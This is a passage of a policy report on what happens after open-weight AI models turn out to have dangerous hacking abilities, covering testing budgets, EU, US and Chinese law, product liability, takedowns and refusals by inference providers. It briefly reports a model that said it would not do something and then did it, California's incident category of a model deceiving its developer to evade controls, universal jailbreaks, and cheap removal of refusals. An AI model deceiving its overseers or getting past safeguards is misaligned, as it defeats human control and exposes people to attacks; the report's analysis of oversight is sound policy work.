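The UK figures give a starting point for estimating the cost of hacking tests. GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task on the tasks that it and Opus 4.6 both solved every time. Seventy tasks at that price would cost about $430, and ten attempts at a network attack would add $460. Harder tasks cost more, so the budget below assumes $1,500 for computing and $3,500 for staff per standard test, and $100,000 for an intensive test, which would use several harnesses and further training. The numbers of tests are also assumptions.

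| Tests in one year | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of 100 models, twice | 200 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Intensive tests of the ten most capable models | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Extra tests after unexpected events | 40 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$2,200,000** |

Running one standard test on all 714,018 models would cost about $3.6 billion, while running it on only the 249 most downloaded would cost about $1.2 million. The download figures date from 2024 and 2025, so the programme would first have to draw up a new list. It would also need a separate budget for biology, where tests require different experts and sometimes laboratory work.

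**What should trigger a test.** Tse and colleagues ask developers to test again after a material change in a model's training, its tools or the way they release it. Once the weights are public, many of the relevant changes happen elsewhere. An outside programme could respond to these events:

- A new harness or training method raises one model's score by at least ten points. The testers then try it on the other leading models.
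- A derivative quickly becomes popular, or its maker advertises a dangerous ability.
- A credible incident report names the model or one of its derivatives.
- A new result crosses a limit that the licensor has published.

Meta has published a threshold for hacking risk. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk from its hacking ability as moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high-risk until harder tests are complete. If all the challenges were equally difficult, a 13% chance of success per attempt would be enough to reach 75%, because 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75. A modest improvement in a harness could therefore bring a model up to the threshold, and anyone with the weights could check this with a similar test.

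Scheduled tests alone would be too slow for the leading models. If tests ran every six months, a new ability would go untested for three months on average. Defenders have only about four to seven months before open-weight models match today's closed ones.

The programme also needs a rule for dropping models. It could stop testing a model when a newer open-weight model of similar size beats it on every test and few people still download the older one. Size matters because a model that runs on a phone can remain useful to an attacker long after a much larger one has outperformed it.

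If ten leading licensors shared the cost of testing, each would pay $220,000 a year. Having licensors pay is a reasonable place to start because they profit from publishing models, but a licensor that pays its own tester directly can influence what gets tested and reported. A common fund would reduce this influence if the testers chose the models and published the results on fixed dates.

Governments could pay instead, as Britain and the United States already do for some tests. Their institutes can work with classified information and handle dangerous results securely. But the institutes' priorities may change when the government does, and a Chinese licensor may not trust an American assessment of its model. Hosting platforms and large inference providers also have a reason to contribute, since sharing results would save them from each testing the same models. It would probably be most practical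 to pay for routine tests from a common fund and have governments pay for those that could produce dangerous information.

### Finding out how much is missed

Nobody has measured how many abilities of published models remain undiscovered. Outsiders' reports are biased because they mostly describe successes. To avoid this bias, researchers could randomly select 300 derivatives of capable models, test them all for the same abilities, and only then check whether a model card or public report had already described what they found.

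If tests found no unreported dangerous ability in any of the 300 derivatives, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such derivatives had one that the tests could detect. If they tested only the 20 random derivatives in the budget above and found none, the share could still be almost 14% at the same confidence level. Testing 300 derivatives at $5,000 each would cost $1.5 million. Comparing the results for the ten models that received both standard and intensive tests would show how much the standard tests miss.

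A similar experiment could measure how well tracing works. With a platform's permission, researchers could upload harmless derivatives under false names, some fine-tuned, some merged and some altered several times. They would count how many the platform matched to the right parent and how many unrelated models it matched by mistake.

Misuse is harder to count, but two incomplete records can give an estimate. Suppose that providers' logs contain n₁ cases of a certain kind of misuse, an incident database contains n₂, and m cases appear in both. If the two sources are independent, the total is roughly

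N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If the logs contain 40 cases, the database contains 30, and 6 appear in both (invented figures), the estimated total is 200 cases. The two sources together contain 64 different cases, so about 136 would be missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

The sources would not be fully independent, because news coverage may lead a provider to search its logs for a case already in the database. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Misuse on private machines never reaches a provider's logs, so the method can't reliably count it. A trusted third party would also have to match the cases, because providers can't simply hand over their records. The most useful version would cover a single model, such as GLM-5.3, for a year and include several large providers. If hardly any cases appeared in both sources, the known cases would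 be a very poor guide to the total.

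## Who is legally obliged to act on a discovery?

Retesting may show that a published model has a dangerous ability, but nobody has to act on the result unless a law requires it. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is a useful test case for the laws. An outsider had shown that the model would help develop exploits, the weights were already public, and there was no known victim.

The law rarely sets a deadline for acting on a newly discovered capability, because most deadlines in AI law start only when harm occurs. The European Union comes closest to requiring a response, but mainly from companies with the most advanced models.

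### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act, even if the model is free. European Commission guidance confirms that the rules apply to providers based outside the EU, so they cover Z.ai as well as France's Mistral.

The official text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date and to give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to have a good understanding of what it can and can't do. If Z.ai had these duties, it would have had to correct its documentation once it knew that CAISI's result was sound.

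Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute them, if the weights and the information on architecture and usage are public. An exempt licensor still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but an inference provider would not learn from either that the model can write exploits.

The exemption spares individual developers and small laboratories a lot of paperwork, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. These are good reasons not to require a full technical file, but weaker reasons to let a company leave a statement in its model card after learning it is false, since correcting it takes a few minutes.

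The exemption also gives licensors who want to avoid paperwork a reason not to add use restrictions after a discovery. If a licensor added them to the licence for its next version, that version might no longer count as open-source under the Act, and the licensor would then have to document it.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Act doesn't yet require updated documentation for LLaMA, Qwen2.5 or the original DeepSeek-R1.

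The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the law's main changes, including later deadlines for many high-risk AI systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The consolidated text of Article 53 shows no amendments, so the open-source exemption is unchanged.

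### When a model counts as a systemic risk

A licensor loses the exemption if its model has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk that is specific to abilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that has a significant effect on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

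The presumption can miss models that companies themselves consider worth testing for serious danger. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip's theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit numbers, that gives

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

Training runs operate well below peak speed, so gpt-oss was probably under the threshold. Including the computing used to generate training data could raise the total. OpenAI still took the danger seriously enough to run a worst-case fine-tuning test.

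An outsider's discovery could still change a model's status. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. If an independent test showed that an open-weight model matched the most advanced closed ones, the licensor would arguably have two weeks to report it. This is the only fixed deadline in the Act that a discovery could plausibly trigger even if no harm has occurred.

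In practice, a licensor could argue that the ability belongs to the outsider's scaffolding and not to the model. It could also argue that GLM-5.2 didn't match the best closed models because it was months behind them at hacking. The second argument shows a weakness in the definition, because a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. A hacking ability that was new in February can still do damage when anyone can download a model with it for free in June.

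The people who led the drafting of the EU's safety code have argued for keeping the category small. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the code with only 5 to 15 providers in mind and warn that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. A narrow category lets the AI Office concentrate its limited staff on frontier companies, but it also leaves most open-weight licensors outside the rules that deal with later discoveries.

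If the licensor does nothing, the Commission can classify the model itself, and the Act's preamble covers models whose status was previously unknown (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*). A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, which could include a newly shown ability (European Commission, *Article 90*). More than half of the panel's members must support the alert (European Commission, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). No rule obliges the panel to send an alert or the Commission to act on one.

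### A discovery is not a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty to assess and reduce risks applies to a discovery but has no deadline. The duty to report doesn't apply to a discovery alone.

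The Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 led to none of these. The preamble supports this reading, since the European Commission's *Recital 115* describes reporting after a model "causes a serious incident". Draft guidance on incidents from the European Commission (2025) doesn't apply here, because it covers high-risk AI systems and explicitly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk.

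Starting the reporting deadline when harm occurs is practical because a death or a power cut has a date. Abilities improve by degrees, and outsiders publish new benchmark results every day, so a duty to report every improvement would overwhelm regulators with trivial results. A better trigger would be an independent test that puts a model above a danger level fixed in advance. Most of the licensors whose models outsiders have improved never published such a level, so the rule would also have to require one.

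### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does require one. The Code spells out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for improvements in ability after the assessment. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar margin, but neither they nor the Code put a number on it.

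The Code also requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model's abilities after release. It suggests bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, public leaderboards, and monitoring of software repositories and forums. These methods work for open weights because none of them depends on seeing users' requests. A signatory that ignored a well-known report like Semgrep's would have trouble showing that it had monitored its model properly.

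When new information undermines the reasons for considering a model safe enough, the signatory must repeat its full risk assessment and update its Model Report, the confidential safety file it gives to the AI Office. The Code's examples closely fit post-release discoveries. They include changes in a model's abilities through further training, extra tools or more computing at the time of use, and developments suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

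The timetable is much looser than the one for incidents:

| Event | Time allowed under the Code |
|---|---|
| A discovery undermines the safety case | A "reasonable amount of time" to update the report |
| The signatory confirms the update | 5 business days to give it to the AI Office |
| The model is involved in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the signatory learns of this |
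| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| The model is involved in a death | 10 days |
| The model is involved in other serious harm | 15 days |

A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to hand over a full update if it provides an interim report without delay. The five-day limit does little to speed up reporting when nobody can say how long the work before it should take. A licensor could spend months checking an outsider's result and still claim to be acting within a reasonable time.

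Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" are unchanged. The Code gives new tools and larger computing budgets as examples of possible changes, so a licensor would struggle to argue that this exception always covers open weights because the file never changes.

If the risk is no longer acceptable, the Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". It mentions adjusting licences as one way to restrict a model, but changing the licence for existing copies is often impossible. This part of the Code makes few allowances for the difference between open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* observes that the Code acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after an open release and puts more weight on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

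The Code also forbids a signatory from retaliating against independent outside evaluators who follow the signatory's disclosure rules, and normally from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But it doesn't guarantee that users will be warned. The signatory publishes a summary of its updated report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so an inference provider could still be unaware of a discovery weeks after the AI Office learns of it.

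### What the Commission can order

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can demand a provider's documents and test the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

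These powers are broad enough to cover a discovery before any harm occurs, but the Commission does not have to use them. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. For an open-weight model, these could include correcting the model card, warning known inference providers and running safety tests before the next release.

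A licensor can only partly withdraw a model. It can take down its own download page, but Article 93 applies to providers and doesn't give the Commission power over every site that holds a copy. A recall would require people to return or disable files that the licensor can't trace. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as any measure that aims at this result, so a licensor might satisfy an order by making a serious attempt. The Act doesn't define recall separately for models.

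### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who retrains an open-weight model can become a provider too. Under the main test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The original model's training compute is often secret. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* gives the limits that apply in that case. The limit is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other models.

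Muennighoff and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 shows how high even the lower limit is. They used about seven hours of one H100's time. At peak speed, this comes to

7 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 operations

They more than doubled the model's score on a mathematics competition using about 1/1,300 of the computing needed to reach the lower limit. The test would also miss most of the techniques in the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which need little computing. Building a better harness uses no training computation.

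Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the test's limit. It adds that the significance of a change depends on the individual case, which leaves some room to act against a small but dangerous modification. Williams and colleagues describe a trade-off between a specific test, which lets people tell whether the rules cover them but needs updating as techniques improve, and a general test based on risk, which lasts longer but leaves people unsure.

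Computing power is a poor basis for deciding who must act on abilities found after release. Using it rightly protects hobbyists from rules meant for large companies, but it also exempts someone who spends a few dollars removing a model's refusals and publishes the result. If that person uses a false name, a regulator may have nobody to contact. EU law requires hosting platforms to provide a way to report illegal content, but a file of weights isn't usually illegal just because the model can help with hacking.

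### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

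Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. **Unauthorised access to the weights that results in death or injury.** Downloading public weights is authorised, and a test injures nobody.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.** A discovery shows only that harm is possible.
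3. **Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.** This also requires a victim.
4. **A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls.** No one has to suffer harm, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to produce it.

An outsider's finding that a model is good at hacking fits none of these. Cohere's report on Qwen3.8 comes closer to the fourth, because the model wrote that it would not do something and then did it. But Cohere was running its own copy, so the model wasn't evading Alibaba's controls.

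*SB 53* also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's digest. This gives a finder somewhere to send evidence of an incident, but it doesn't make a test result count as an incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but only for risks from their internal use of models.

SB 53's documentation duties mostly apply to new releases. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that developers must publish reports when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A better harness built by someone else wouldn't trigger this requirement, because the developer hasn't deployed anything new.

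The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These requirements could have more effect, because a developer that promises in its framework to reassess a model after a major discovery may make that voluntary promise legally binding. Meta's promise to update its risk report promptly when circumstances change could become binding in this way if the law covers the model in question. However, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

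The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A later discovery doesn't make a model card dishonest if it was accurate on release, but a licensor that repeated the old claim after confirming the discovery would be harder to defend. No court is known to have decided whether leaving the old card online counts as repeating the claim.

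New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act largely follows California's list of incidents, so a discovery alone won't trigger the deadline. The bill that legislators first passed was somewhat broader. It included certain events, such as a critical failure of safeguards, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A higher score on a hacking test would not have been enough even under that version.

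The federal government imposes no equivalent duty. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Such access could reveal a capability earlier, but the framework wouldn't oblige anyone to act when outsiders discover one after release.

### China's guidance and its rules on software flaws

Chinese companies published many of the models in which outsiders found new abilities in 2026, so China's rules matter well outside China. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, includes recommendations for open-source providers and communities. The framework is official guidance, not a statute, so a foreign user couldn't rely on it to compel a correction. It can still influence what companies such as Z.ai and Alibaba do, especially if regulators or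 standards bodies adopt its recommendations.

The binding rules mostly concern services and content. *Beyond the Binary* notes that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A company that finds its public service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they have little bearing on an exploit that someone develops abroad with a downloaded copy.

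Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. If GLM-5.2 found a flaw in a Chinese company's router, that company would have to report the flaw once it knew. Z.ai wouldn't have to report that its model was good at finding such flaws, unless officials interpreted "product vulnerability" broadly enough to include a model's abilities.

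### The American duty to warn after sale

Even without an AI law, a licensor that fails to give a warning might have to compensate someone who is later harmed. The best-known American statement of this duty is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. The Restatement is a summary by legal experts and has force only where courts adopt it. Section 10 requires a seller to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would, and it sets four conditions for when a reasonable seller would warn.

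The seller must know, or have good reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. Z.ai almost certainly knew of the tests of GLM-5.2, because journalists had asked it about them. Proving a substantial risk is harder. A court would want to know how much the model added to what attackers could already do, so marginal risk would matter in law as well as in policy. Courts have long expected drug makers to monitor their medicines after sale, but the duty to keep looking for risks is weaker for ordinary products. A licensor that never heard of a finding might therefore not be liable for missing it.

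The people to warn must be identifiable and probably unaware of the danger. Car makers can identify owners from registration records, but a licensor has no list of everyone holding a copy of its weights. It knows the main inference providers and can find many owners of labelled derivatives. If a government institute has published the discovery, some of them will already have heard about it, which weakens the case for a separate warning. The case is stronger when someone reports the discovery privately to the licensor, because then only the licensor can tell them.

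A warning must also be able to reach these people, and they must be able to act on it. An inference provider can filter requests, and a company running an AI agent can restrict the agent's network access. But someone planning an attack can also use the warning. This is a reason to send providers a targeted message rather than make a public announcement when a discovery isn't widely known.

Finally, the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning. Suppose that contacting 40 inference providers costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point (invented figures). The expected saving is

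0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

A reasonable licensor would send that warning. Tracing every anonymous download could cost far more and might prevent almost nothing.

Open weights can thus meet all four conditions for known inference providers and business customers, but usually fail the second for everyone else. Even in the stronger cases, the Restatement may not apply, because it treats a product mainly as a tangible object, though it allows for things distributed in a similar way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but that case concerned a finished app. The Restatement also covers distribution in a commercial transaction, and a free download may not be one.

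The victim must then show that the missing warning caused the harm. If a criminal used a private copy of GLM-5.2 to attack a hospital, warning inference providers would have made no difference. The claim would be much stronger if the criminal had used a commercial provider that would have blocked the requests after a warning. Courts may also blame the criminal alone, unless the attack was a foreseeable result of the licensor's silence.

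The duty to recall a product, in Section 11 of the Restatement, is narrower than the duty to warn. A seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. American product law therefore gives a licensor more reason to send warnings than to try to recover its weights.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

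The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whose status was long disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released before then, such as gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, probably stay under the old rules, but it is unclear how the date applies when someone first downloads one of them in 2027.

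Victims must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A hidden tendency to send files to an outside server could well count as a defect. It is more doubtful whether an ability to find security flaws would, since many users want the model to have it.

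A later discovery affects the claim differently depending on whether the manufacturer still controls the product. Courts normally judge a product's safety as of when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control for longer, courts judge safety as of when that control ended, and the manufacturer may be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

Both parts of the directive's test of control are awkward to apply to open weights. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates itself or through someone else. Z.ai can publish a repaired version of GLM but can't install it on anyone's machine. The preamble suggests that a manufacturer isn't liable when an owner fails to install an available safety update, so publishing a repair should give the licensor some protection. The preamble also makes clear that the directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to provide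 updates.

A manufacturer also has control over changes by others that it authorises or consents to. A permissive licence allows everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading could make the licensor responsible for derivatives it has never seen. A court would probably resist that result, because general permission to modify a file is different from approval of a particular change. The directive already treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. Still, licensors have reason to want an early ruling on whether a permissive licence counts as authorising every change.

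The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This should protect a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free. It may not protect a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service, as Z.ai and Moonshot arguably do. If a business builds exempt software into its own product, it is liable for defects in that product, but the unpaid developer is not.

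Many hacking victims couldn't claim under the directive, which compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company whose network an attacker has damaged would have to sue under other laws. An individual with a valid claim against a foreign manufacturer can often sue an importer or the manufacturer's EU representative instead, but there may be neither when someone downloads weights directly from abroad.

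### Duties and gaps in December 2026

The table applies these rules to a discovery that hasn't yet caused harm. It leaves out contracts, which may give a business customer additional rights.

| Actor | Duty | Trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor of an exempt open-source model in the EU | None to update its technical documentation | Systemic-risk status would end the exemption | The model card can stay wrong |
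| Licensor of a model with systemic risk in the EU | Assess and reduce the risk; notify the Commission of the model's status | Continuous for risk; two weeks for notification | No fixed date for responding to a discovery |
| Signatory of the EU Code | Reassess the model and update its Model Report | Good reason to think the safety case no longer holds | "Reasonable" time has no limit, and users may not see the update |
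| Large developer in California | Follow its own safety framework; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | The framework's own terms, or a new statement | A discovery is not a reportable incident |
| Large developer in New York | None yet | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The 72-hour deadline will apply to incidents, not discoveries |
| Licensor in China | Official guidance on open-source models; binding rules for public services | Illegal content on a service, or a flaw in a network product | No known deadline for reporting a model's new ability |
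| Foreign licensor | Same EU duties as a European one | Placing the model on the EU market | Hard to enforce against a company with no assets or representative there |
| Known modifier | Provider's duties in the EU, for large modifications only | Usually a third of the original training computation | Cheap fine-tuning and scaffolding fall below it |
| Anonymous modifier | Same rules in theory | Same threshold | Nobody to notify, fine or sue |
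| Inference provider | No specific duty to respond under these AI laws | Becoming a provider itself, or general liability after harm | May never receive a warning |
| European Commission | None; it may investigate and request measures | Its own inquiry or an expert panel's alert | It can choose not to act, and can't reach every copy |
| US seller, where courts follow section 10 | Warn people it can identify | All four conditions met | Liability comes only after harm, and free weights may not qualify |

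## What can still be done about a dangerous ability in circulation?

Most of the companies that could respond to a discovery have no legal duty to, so whether they do depends largely on how much good it would do. Because a licensor can't undo a release, Tse and colleagues call for responses across the whole ecosystem when a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, but they don't say which measures to try first.

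Nobody can reduce the abilities of a model that is already public. A response can only make the model harder to get or run, or make its misuse less harmful.

Tse and colleagues also divide potential misusers by skill. Ordinary users rely on published tools and jailbreaks, skilled developers can modify a model on one machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully. A few organisations have resources comparable to the licensor's. The table gives rough estimates of which of these groups each measure stops.

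| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Time to take effect | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor stops distributing the model | Ordinary users who try only the official page | Minutes | They lose the most trustworthy source |
| Platform removes or gates the model and its derivatives | Ordinary users and some skilled developers | Hours to weeks | Mistaken removals, or a wait for approval |
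| Inference providers refuse certain uses | People who can't run the model themselves | Days | Blocked security work |
| Licensor publishes a safer successor | Careless users, but few attackers | Months | Switching and retesting |
| Defenders get early notice and help | Attackers of any skill, if defenders act in time | Weeks to months | Staff time |
| Checks outside AI get stronger | Attackers using any model | Days for a software fix, years for a law | Small delays |

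### Licensors that took their models down

Microsoft has withdrawn open models at least twice. In April 2024 it published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because it had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

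VibeVoice, a speech generator, is closer to a post-release discovery. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 and removed its code 11 days later, after finding that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The company also took the largest version off Hugging Face, but a user had uploaded a copy on 4 September. *vibevoice-models*, a mirror that includes this copy, keeps the original MIT licence. Microsoft's page also still links to the weights of a smaller version, so the withdrawal was only partial.

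By August 2026 someone had converted the large model into a compressed format. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* reports that this version ran on one consumer graphics card and needed about 0.18 seconds of computing per second of speech. At that rate, a 52-second recording takes about nine seconds.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them had called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway said it was carrying out a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Two years later, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* still offered a mirror of the model on the same site.

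These cases may make removal look more futile than it is, because journalists are more likely to write about a withdrawn model that reappears than one that nobody copied. A surviving copy also isn't evidence that many people use it. If a withdrawal cut downloads by 90%, the ability would still be in circulation, but far fewer casual users would have it.

### Removal by hosting platforms

A platform can remove derivatives as well as the original model. In 2022, Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, a derivative that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an offensive web forum. *GPT-4chan*, by oobabooga, then directed users to torrents and direct downloads elsewhere. Another developer later trained two replacements from newer Meta and Mistral models and announced them on Hugging Face in *GPT4chan Series Release*. They weren't exact substitutes, because their training data left out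 the forum's politics board, but they show that removing a model doesn't stop people from training similar ones.

Users can also hide a banned model. After the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a separate website where people can enter a model's old name, address or digital fingerprint and find the new copy. Hugging Face could use the same fingerprints to block exact copies, though not altered ones.

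Hugging Face doesn't always remove models that people report. When the news site Transformer sent it links to models for making sexual deepfakes, it took down only some, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the platform had deleted models that made the Chinese president sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Hugging Face also hosts thousands of language models without safeguards, according to Transformer, so removing all the unsafe derivatives of one model would be a large job.

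Even a quick removal can come too late. In May 2026 a repository that imitated an OpenAI model installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and recorded over 240,000 downloads before the platform removed it. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* notes that automated accounts gave it most of its likes, so the download count may also be inflated. A platform will usually need longer to decide about a useful model with a disputed ability than about malware, which nobody defends hosting.

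A platform that is unsure can first gate the model by asking people to identify themselves and state a purpose before downloading it. Researchers keep their access, and the platform can remove the gate if the finding proves wrong. One approved user can still repost the weights, so gating is mainly useful in the first days after a discovery or for a model that few people have copied.

### Does a model's size limit who can run it?

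VibeVoice fits on a single graphics card, but GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast. The model uses only some of them for each token, but a fast system has to keep all of them in memory. At 8 bits per weight, they take up

744 billion × 1 byte = 744 gigabytes

The model's weights take up 744 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, or 372 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need ten chips at 8 bits or five at 4 bits. Sixteen chips would leave room for the model's working memory. Renting sixteen would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

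Downloading the weights is a much smaller obstacle. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest models lies mostly with well-resourced actors. That is reasonable for extensive retraining, but running a model takes far less money. A bill of $1,150 a day would deter most hobbyists, though a successful ransomware gang could easily afford it. The hardware may also get cheaper. One commenter on Hugging Face claims that four small desktop AI computers are enough to run GLM-5.2 for security investigations, although okuvshynov had found the model far too slow at home.

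Attackers still have a reason to prefer a hosted service because it is cheap. UK AISI put the cost of one attempt at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 at about $46. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects that if reputable providers refused such work, criminals would sell access to open models much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. One criminal with 16 chips could serve many customers, so no attacker would have to pay for a whole system. Customers would have to trust that the seller wasn't cheating them or working with the police.

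The share of misuse that refusals prevent is roughly

h × c × d × (1 − s)

Here h is the share of misuse that goes through hosted services, c is the share of that traffic handled by cooperating providers, d is the share of harmful requests they detect, and s is the share of blocked attackers who carry on elsewhere. With invented values of h = 70%, c = 80%, d = 60% and s = 50%, refusals prevent about 17% of misuse. If 90% of blocked attackers carry on elsewhere, the figure falls to about 3%.

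The larger a model is, the harder it is for users who lose hosted access to move elsewhere. Restricting hosted access is therefore a real control on a model as large as GLM-5.2, at least against people with little money or skill. It is a very weak control on a model that runs on a laptop, and smaller models keep improving.

### Refusals that block defenders

Providers can filter requests with ready-made tools. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Some harmful requests will get through. The testing organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. But a company that runs the model itself can fix a filter for all its customers at once.

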